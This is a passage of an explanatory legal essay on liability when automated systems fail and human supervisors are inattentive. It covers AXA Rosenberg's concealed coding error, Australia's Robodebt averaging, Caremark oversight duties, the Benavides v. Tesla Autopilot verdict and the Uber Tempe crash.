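The penalty was about 12% of the clients' losses at AXA Rosenberg and 55% at Two Sigma, so penalties do not simply rise with dishonesty. The two cases are 14 years apart, though, and Two Sigma's penalty also covered a separate violation. The firm had required departing staff to state that they had not complained to any government agency, which could deter people from raising a warning outside the firm.

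The individual consequences at AXA Rosenberg were more severe. The senior official, co-founder Barr Rosenberg, paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry, the SEC (2011) announced that September. The SEC charged him under a fraud provision that requires intent or recklessness, whereas negligence is enough under the provisions it used against the firm.

In its announcement, the SEC blamed the $217 million on the failure to tell clients. But the estimate in its order covers every month in which the error affected an account, and the error ran for over two years before anyone found it. For that earlier period, the SEC relied instead on the fact that nobody had independently checked the programmers' code. The law firm Cadwalader complained that the order gave other advisers little guidance on avoiding similar action. The complaint is fair about testing, since the SEC did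 not explain how much would have been enough, but advisers did not need guidance to know that they shouldn't lie to the board.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the software worked as its designers intended, but the method was unlawful. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government spread the income in people's tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported when claiming benefits. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why or owe a debt.

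Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The benefit is $600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The person correctly reports no income and receives $600 each time. Averaging spreads the $26,000 of wages over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned $1,000 in each and to have been entitled to only $150. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

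The error was predictable, since people on benefits often have irregular work. The Robodebt scheme assumed that many of them earned steadily all year. The welfare researcher Peter Whiteford said in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that experts had long known this to be false. A lawyer quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal journal, said that an annual figure cannot establish what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

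#### What officials had been told

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, traced the warnings to before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with the law. A February 2015 briefing told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan needed new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The commission, as quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), considered that Morrison should have asked why the advice had apparently reversed but "chose not to inquire". Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the commission's findings against him.

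Once the scheme was running, people challenged their debts before a tribunal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with averaged debts and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The government never appealed, and it carried on averaging. An official could have cited the 114 cases to argue that the law was unsettled, but the usual way to settle it was to appeal, which would have made the cases public.

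Some officials also misled the people who were checking. In March 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), published its findings on six people whom the inquiry had referred to it. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* records that one official intentionally misled the other department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that in 2017 another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

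#### From "should have known" to "knew"

The parties settled the compensation claims twice, on different evidence of what officials knew. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy approved a payment of A$112 million on top of refunds. He held that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He also considered the negligence claims weak because he doubted that the government owed a duty of care.

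The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had not seen. These supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and had a similar state of mind about the harm. Evidence of what officials knew therefore supported a claim that didn't depend on a duty of care, the weakest point in the claimants' negligence case. In September 2025 the attorney-general, Rowland, announced a further A$475 million in compensation (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*), and Justice Jonathan Beach approved it in June 2026.

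Officials' knowledge explains only part of the difference between the two sums, because the second settlement also compensates psychiatric injury, including that of people bereaved by deaths linked to the debts. No court has tried the misfeasance claim. Still, Beach thought it was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known, than for the launch in 2015. Officials might have been merely careless at the start, but their decision to continue was much harder to defend.

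### When directors ignore a warning

Shareholders sometimes try to hold a company's directors personally responsible for ignored warnings. The leading law comes from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company's illegal payments to doctors, the state's Court of Chancery recognised that directors have a duty to oversee the business. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they have a system and consciously fail to monitor it. Ignored warnings usually fall under the second kind of breach.

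*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was a first-branch case. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. It said directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business, and food safety is among the most central risks for a company that sells only ice cream.

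Shareholders relied on both branches in the Boeing litigation, which involved an automated system. Software on the 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and a second in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In 2021 the Court of Chancery held that shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash, and that it then ignored the crash as a red flag, treating it largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

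Few of these suits get that far. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless. Before they can question any witnesses, shareholders also usually have to plead specific facts about what the board knew, relying on minutes and other company records. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, although the shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack. The judge thought the oversight was poor but saw no bad faith. Successful oversight claims also typically involve directors who broke the law or allowed the company to break it, and the SolarWinds directors had done neither.

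### Does the law reward firms for not looking?

If knowing about a flaw increases a firm's liability, the firm may prefer not to search for flaws. Suppose it can find and repair a flaw for $500,000, and the unrepaired flaw has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million claim. If firms were liable only for flaws they knew about, not searching would cost nothing. If they are also liable for flaws they should have found, not searching has an expected cost of $1 million, so the search is worthwhile. The incentive to search therefore depends heavily on how often claimants can prove that a careful firm would have looked. If they could prove it only 30% of the time, the expected cost of not searching would fall to $300,000, less than the cost of finding and repairing the flaw.

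A firm that searches thoroughly for weaknesses can create more evidence against itself. An audit might find 200 weaknesses when the engineers can repair 20 a month. If one still waiting for repair causes an accident, a claimant will produce the page that lists it. A sensible court would ask whether the firm repaired the worst weaknesses first and limited the risk from the rest in the meantime, but jurors may find the page more persuasive than the firm's explanation. Some American courts have protected candid internal reviews from use as evidence, to encourage firms to carry them out, though most have refused.

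Directors have the clearest incentive not to look for problems, because asking for detailed reports creates the records that a claimant needs. A board that has a modest reporting system and never hears bad news is fairly safe under both branches of *Caremark*.

Employees who speak up can take some reassurance from the AXA Rosenberg case. The SEC (2012) took no action against a senior executive who had played a limited part in the concealment, citing his cooperation and his efforts to get colleagues to tell the chief executive. However, it also gave weight to his retirement from the industry and stated that the decision created no rights for anyone else.

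Disclosing a flaw can also drive clients away. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports that the firm's assets under management fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error. The risk of losing clients gives a manager a strong reason to hide a flaw, and a lighter regulatory penalty would not remove that reason.

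## How far must a designer guard against an inattentive human supervisor?

The regulators who fined Citigroup expected it to plan for its traders' mistakes. But Citigroup employed those traders, and could train or discipline them. Driver-assistance software steers, brakes or accelerates while a human must keep watching the road, so the carmaker that sells it leaves the supervision to a customer it may never meet. *Benavides v. Tesla* produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, and the outcome depended on how much the company had to do to keep that customer attentive.

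Engineers grade driving automation on a scale that runs up to Level 5, at which a car can drive itself anywhere. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so it can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to watch for hazards and respond to them throughout. Any system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which it is meant to work.

### How a car checks that its driver is watching

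A car can't measure attention directly, so it measures something that usually accompanies it. Tesla's 2019 cars measured torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car displayed a message and then sounded a chime, which grew more insistent. After three warnings, the car switched off Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, for the rest of the drive. The lawyers in *Benavides* called this lockout a "strikeout".

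A driver can easily rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla owners also shared tricks for fooling the steering-wheel torque sensor, such as propping an orange or a water bottle in the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only make recommendations, investigated a fatal 2016 Tesla crash and called torque a "poor surrogate" for a driver's engagement.

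Some other manufacturers point a camera at the driver's face to see where the driver is looking. The camera can detect a driver who looks down with both hands on the wheel, but it may miss one who stares at the road while thinking about something else.

The chimes and messages are soft blocks, since the driver can satisfy them and carry on. A lockout is supposed to be a hard block, but it is one only if the driver cannot undo it.

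### The crash at Key Largo

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly for a 100-mile trip between Boca Raton and Key Largo that he made two or three times a week. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) gives the fullest account of how he used the car. In that order, Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims and expert evidence would go to a jury.

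According to the car's log, McGee had Autopilot on for 84% to 91% of his driving time. In three months he had 23 strikeouts, roughly one per commute, and a warning about every 10 miles. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot, which took him two and a half minutes on average. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his access or give him any more training.

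On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was driving on Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road with curves and hardly any lighting. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he was able to use it there. The software limited the speed to 45 mph on such roads. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, and the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. He had already had one strikeout on this drive, and one more chime would have given him another.

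About a minute after the dashboard message, McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road was about to end at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a message on the screen. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

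McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. Video from the car shows that it detected the stop sign at 61 metres (about 200 feet), just over two seconds away. On this evidence, an attentive driver would have had much longer to react than the car did.

Tesla pointed out that the sensor had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so a quicker alert about missing hands would not have helped. Bloom thought this fact supported the other side, since by the car's measure McGee was supervising it when it crashed.

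### What the judge left to the jury

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and settled separately with McGee. Tesla asked for summary judgment, a ruling before trial that no reasonable jury could find against it. A judge must read disputed evidence in the claimants' favour at that stage, so Bloom's June 2025 order shows what a jury could reasonably find, not that the car was defective.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
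|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Went to the jury | Expert evidence that the design contributed to the crash |
| Failure to warn | Went to the jury | Dashboard messages did not name the danger, and the manual may have been too hard to reach |
| Defective manufacture | Dismissed | No evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed | The victims had not relied on anything Tesla said |
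| Punitive damages | Went to the jury | Evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have reduced it |

#### Three alleged defects

The claimants' experts were Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs crashes, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. Both said the car should have prevented Autopilot from running outside its operational design domain. Tesla replied that in a Level 2 system, the driver decides where to use it. Bloom noted that Tesla did not leave every such decision to the driver, because Autosteer would not run with a door open, the seatbelt unfastened or the headlights off. The car could also detect what class of road it was on. The 45 mph limit on Card Sound Road supports this, since the software could apply it only after detecting that the road was not a highway.

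The experts also criticised the driver monitoring. Moore said each strikeout should have disabled Autopilot for a week. Under that rule, McGee's strikeout earlier in the drive would have left him without Autopilot at the junction. Tesla objected that week-long bans would have changed the timing of all the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could say whether a ban would have been in force that day. Bloom called the objection persuasive but left it to the jury. She reasoned that McGee would either have driven more carefully to avoid the bans or kept incurring them.

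A third possibility is that McGee would have learned to keep a hand on the wheel without watching the road, as he was doing when he crashed. A longer lockout does little good if the sensor that triggers it can't detect when a driver has looked away. Cummings's criticism that Tesla should have used a camera avoids this problem.

The last alleged defect was that the car detected obstacles and did nothing. Tesla said it had designed the emergency brake and collision warning for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. Neither expert could name another car that would have stopped. This did not matter under Florida law, because a claimant can rely on what ordinary consumers expect, as in *Barker*, without showing that a better design existed.

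Bloom also excluded Moore's criticism that Tesla's training for new owners was inadequate, because he could not explain what they needed to learn or how learning it would have made this crash less likely. Bloom let Cummings testify about training because Cummings tied the criticism to McGee's specific misunderstanding that the car would avoid collisions.

#### Why the driver's fault did not end the case

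Much of Tesla's best evidence came from McGee. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. No one disputed that in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to prevent the crash.

But in Florida an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each contributed substantially. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent. A jury could therefore treat his inattention as partly a result of the design, and blame both him and Tesla.

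McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car. Bloom compared him to a captain who remains responsible for the voyage but trusts the first mate to step in. The comparison is helpful because a driver can know they are responsible and still misjudge what will happen if they look away for three seconds.

Causation is still the weakest part of the case. People drop phones in ordinary cars, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have stayed off his phone without Autopilot. But the claimants did not have to prove that. Someone steering an ordinary car along a dark road has to keep correcting its course, which is a strong reason not to reach for the floor at 62 mph. Bloom accepted a similar argument from Moore about McGee's driving in general.

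#### Warnings that the driver had not read

The manual contained pages of warnings, including one that relying on the cruise control to avoid a collision could cause serious injury or death. McGee had not read them. In Florida, that normally defeats a claim that a warning was inadequate, because he would not have read better wording either. The exception is when the manufacturer is to blame for the warning going unread, and Cummings said the manual, which Tesla supplied on the car's touchscreen, was hard to access.

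McGee had seen dashboard messages telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom considered these closer to instructions than warnings because they did not say what could happen if he disobeyed.

The claimants also relied on McGee's testimony that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the manual. This helps show that the wording was too weak, but it undermines the argument that the warnings were too hard to access. If reading them would not have changed his mind, making them easier to find would not have prevented the crash.

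### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the claimants' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay its third. According to the Reuters reporter Stempel, Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for them to share. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to the electric vehicle news site Electrek (2026).

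Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and that the jury should not have heard about dissimilar accidents, statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, or the company's handling of the crash data. It also sought a new trial if any one of the theories put to the jury lacked enough evidence. That argument could matter on appeal because the theory about emergency braking is much weaker than the one about where Autopilot could be used. Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict.

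Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. Business groups did the same. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

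#### The punitive damages

The $200 million in punitive damages is the part of the award most likely to shrink. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied this cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and its allies apply the cap to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which allows only $127.7 million. They cite a 2023 tobacco case in which Florida's highest court compared the punitive award with the damages left after the reduction for fault. They also point out that under Bloom's approach, a defendant who was 1% to blame for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and could owe $3 million in punitive damages. Their reading seems better.

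Tesla's supporters also want the punitive damages removed altogether. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". In *Tesla v. Banner* (February 2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow a punitive claim over another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards. Federal judges applying Florida law usually have to follow such decisions.

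Bloom distinguished *Banner* because the claimants in her case could show that the NTSB had recommended restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for, that another manufacturer had done so, and that Tesla could have done the same. The recommendation was a red flag in the sense used earlier, and Tesla never replied to it. Tesla argued that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can order recalls, had rejected the recommendation. But the letter it cited was dated June 2020, over a year after the crash, so Tesla could not have relied on it when McGee was driving.

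### Should a maker have to add features that were not standard?

The Chamber's main argument is about liability and applies to far more products than cars. The claimants wanted a block on using Autopilot outside its intended roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber says none of these was customary in 2019, so ordinary consumers would not have expected them. Florida law also requires a court to judge a design by what was known when the product was made. Jurors in 2025 had seen six more years of progress and could easily mistake the lack of a newer feature for a defect in the older design.

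The Chamber is largely right about industry custom. Bloom's order states that at least two other manufacturers had restricted their systems by 2019, and quotes Cummings naming General Motors and Ford. But Ford did not launch its BlueCruise system until 2021, and Cadillac, which the claimants also cited, is a General Motors brand. That leaves only General Motors, as Tesla said. Its Super Cruise system let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which arguably called for stricter safeguards.

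However, the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could also find only one company with radios on its boats, and he lost. The Florida statute that the Chamber cites refers to the state of "scientific and technical knowledge", which concerns what was possible more than what was common. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was intended for.

The Chamber's argument also fits some of the three features better than others. Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on Card Sound Road using information the car already had. Tracking the driver's eyes with a camera requires suitable hardware. The experts could not name any car that could brake for objects outside its lane, and this kind of braking can cause rear-end collisions when a car brakes for hazards that don't exist. The verdict is therefore easiest to defend if it rests on the first feature.

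The Chamber adds that nobody claims every car needs these features. Tesla needed them only because it offered Autopilot, so a manufacturer could reduce its liability by offering no assistance, even if assistance saves lives. This is a serious objection, but it leaves out why the claimants treated the Model S differently. They said Autopilot itself made drivers less attentive, a danger an ordinary car does not create.

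Whether a restriction improves safety depends on figures that are hard to obtain. Suppose that on ordinary roads a system prevents eight serious crashes a year and causes ten by making drivers complacent. Keeping it off those roads would avoid two crashes overall. If the system caused only five, the same restriction would lead to three more crashes. Tesla published a safety report as evidence that Autopilot was much safer than ordinary driving, but the claimants said the report misrepresented the accident rates.

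The Chamber overstates the facts when it says that McGee overrode every safety feature in the car. Autopilot stays engaged while the driver presses the accelerator by up to 20%, and McGee pressed it no further than that. The two sides disputed whether this turned off the emergency brake. In a fatal Texas crash described in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver pressed the pedal all the way down and drove into a family's home. A driver who does that has clearly taken over, but McGee was controlling the speed while the car steered, so it is harder to say who was driving.

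### The jury that sided with Tesla

In October 2023 a state jury in Riverside County, California, reached the opposite result in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway at about 65 mph in 2019 and hit a palm tree. The crash killed Lee and seriously injured his two passengers. Tesla said Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jurors deliberated for several days and cleared Tesla by a vote of 9 to 3, although Marquette Law School writes that they had "no trouble" doing so.

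The two verdicts are compatible because the juries answered different questions. The California claimants said that the car had suddenly steered itself off the road, and the jury found no manufacturing defect. In Miami, Bloom dismissed the manufacturing claim, and the jury considered whether a system that worked as designed did enough to keep its driver attentive. The California verdict has little bearing on that question. In the Miami case, there was also no doubt that Autopilot was engaged, at least in part, as McGee approached the junction, and the people he hit had neither driven the car nor chosen to ride in it.

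### What the safety agencies found

The agencies looked at many crashes together, so they could see patterns that a jury hearing a single case cannot. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that six carmakers restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. After a later crash, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task".

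NHTSA also investigated, and found crashes across all versions of Tesla's hardware in which drivers had reacted late or not at all. It described a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that the system did much of the driving and encouraged drivers to trust it, but did too little to check that they were paying attention.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars (recall 23V-838), though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. A software update added more prominent alerts, extra checks on the driver, and suspension from Autosteer for repeated misuse. Cummings thought the suspension would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash. Tesla argued that there was no evidence a week's suspension changes how people drive, but Bloom found this hard to accept because Tesla had since adopted one.

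Tesla's update did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, and it told Tesla about 20 crashes in cars that already had it. Fourteen of them were frontal crashes or involved drivers switching the system off by accident. Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, since some would happen with any system, and the count is hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

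Ford's BlueCruise already had two of the features that the *Benavides* claimants wanted. It works only on mapped highways and uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. In early 2024, two cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and killed three people. The NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations, and NHTSA reported in January 2025 that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or above, to avoid false alarms. The Chamber is right that this trade-off is real. The crashes also show that a manufacturer can confine a system to suitable roads, monitor the driver with a camera, and still depend on that driver to see a stopped car in time.

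### When marketing undermines the supervisor

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it thought the name suggested that drivers were not in control. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Even a share that small can cause many crashes if those drivers look away from the road.

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over the name "Autopilot" and the company's other marketing. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in California for 30 days. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

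The department did not have to prove that the marketing had caused a crash. In Miami, the claimants lost their misrepresentation claim because neither victim had relied on Tesla's statements, and McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. But Bloom held that the same statements were relevant to the warning claim, where the issue was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot would be obvious to an ordinary consumer. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Musk had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Such statements made it harder for Tesla to argue that everyone knew the driver had to keep watching.

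## When is the human supervisor to blame?

The jurors in *Benavides* could divide the blame between the driver and the carmaker, but a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant, even if someone else was also at fault. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Arizona prosecutors could charge the company, the employee it paid to watch the road, or both.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber was testing software meant to drive a Volvo SUV along mapped routes without help. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk.

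The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. Footage from a camera in the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log recorded no input from her.

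| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, holds back braking for a second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she steers | Starts to steer |

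Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was crossing. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the software's maximum force as soon as it predicted the collision would have cut this to under 20 mph.

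Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory-fitted system prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post by the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. Only an operator who waited for the car's alert would have had to respond that quickly, and nobody could have reacted in the fifth of a second that remained.

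### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber banned phones in its test cars and could dismiss operators who used them. It had video that it could use to enforce the ban, but supervisors rarely looked at it, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash, and she had received a performance award a few months earlier.

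Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one watching the road and the other noting unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a simpler tablet for the notes, so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice if she used her phone.

Uber knew from the 18 violations that operators were looking away from the road. That was enough for it to conclude that it should check the footage more often, even if it did not foresee this particular crash.

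The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's lax regulation of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. These are not findings of legal fault, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in damages claims over the accidents they describe.

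### Why only the operator faced charges

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, and the NTSB did not adopt its report until eight months later. She also asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

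The case went back to local prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Because she took a plea deal, no jury considered how far Uber's choices had contributed to her inattention.

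Uber was probably harder to charge because its failings were spread over many decisions, such as disabling the Volvo's automatic braking, removing the second operator and leaving the video unwatched. Each decision had a technical or business reason, and different people may have made them. A camera recorded Vasquez looking away seconds before the impact. That makes the case against her easier to prove, but it doesn't make her the person who could most easily have prevented the death, since Uber could have decided months earlier to keep the second operator.

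### Other drivers in the criminal courts

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in December 2019 when his Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. A Tesla engineer testified that no brakes were applied, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) says the case was probably the first US felony prosecution of a driver using a partially automated system.

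Aziz Riad faced more than seven years in prison. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* reports that he was sentenced to two years' probation with 90 days of house arrest and community service. He also had to pay $23,000 to the victims' families. A lawyer for one family told Fortune that limiting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would probably have prevented the crash. The Miami jury could weigh the lack of that limit against McGee's fault and make Tesla pay a share of the damages. Because Aziz Riad's case was a prosecution of the driver alone, the missing limit could at most have helped him contest causation or seek a lighter sentence.

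Neither plea produced a ruling on how attentive a supervisor must be, and two later American cases had unusual facts. In one, police in Pennsylvania charged a driver with homicide while intoxicated over the fatal BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia. Her lawyer raised the question of causation, according to Associated Press' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged* (2024). Ford had designed its cruise control to ignore stationary objects at high speed. The defence can argue that the car would not have braked for a sober driver either, while the prosecution can argue that this is why the driver had to be sober.

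Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter in the Texas case described earlier, where a Tesla hit a family's home. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that he told police the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, a more advanced system than Autopilot, and that he had "passed out". Tesla says he had overridden the system with the accelerator. If he lost consciousness without warning, it would be hard to call him reckless, whether or not he had overridden the system.

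In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a "guiding case" that holds drivers responsible even when they use assisted driving. MLex's *China 'guiding case' sets criminal liability for intoxicated drivers using assisted driving* (2026) reports that it is the court's first statement on criminal liability with assisted driving. A former judge quoted by the Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog about the court, calls such cases "de facto binding" on lower courts. In this case, a drunk driver named Wang fitted a device that mimicked a hand on the wheel, according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026), then slept in the passenger seat until the car stopped in the road. He was sentenced to a month and a half in detention and fined 4,000 yuan.

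The court held that drivers remain fully responsible after switching on assisted driving, as Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports. The ruling is broad, but the case was easy because Wang had deliberately defeated the car's monitoring and the conviction did not require an injury. The ruling is much less helpful for judging a sober driver whose attention drifts for three seconds. In another Chinese case, a drunk driver slept for over 100 km, and his car stopped on a highway, which led to a collision that injured several people. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that he received the same detention and fine as Wang, which suggests that the courts were punishing the drinking and the risk more than the outcome.

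### Can people keep watching a reliable machine?

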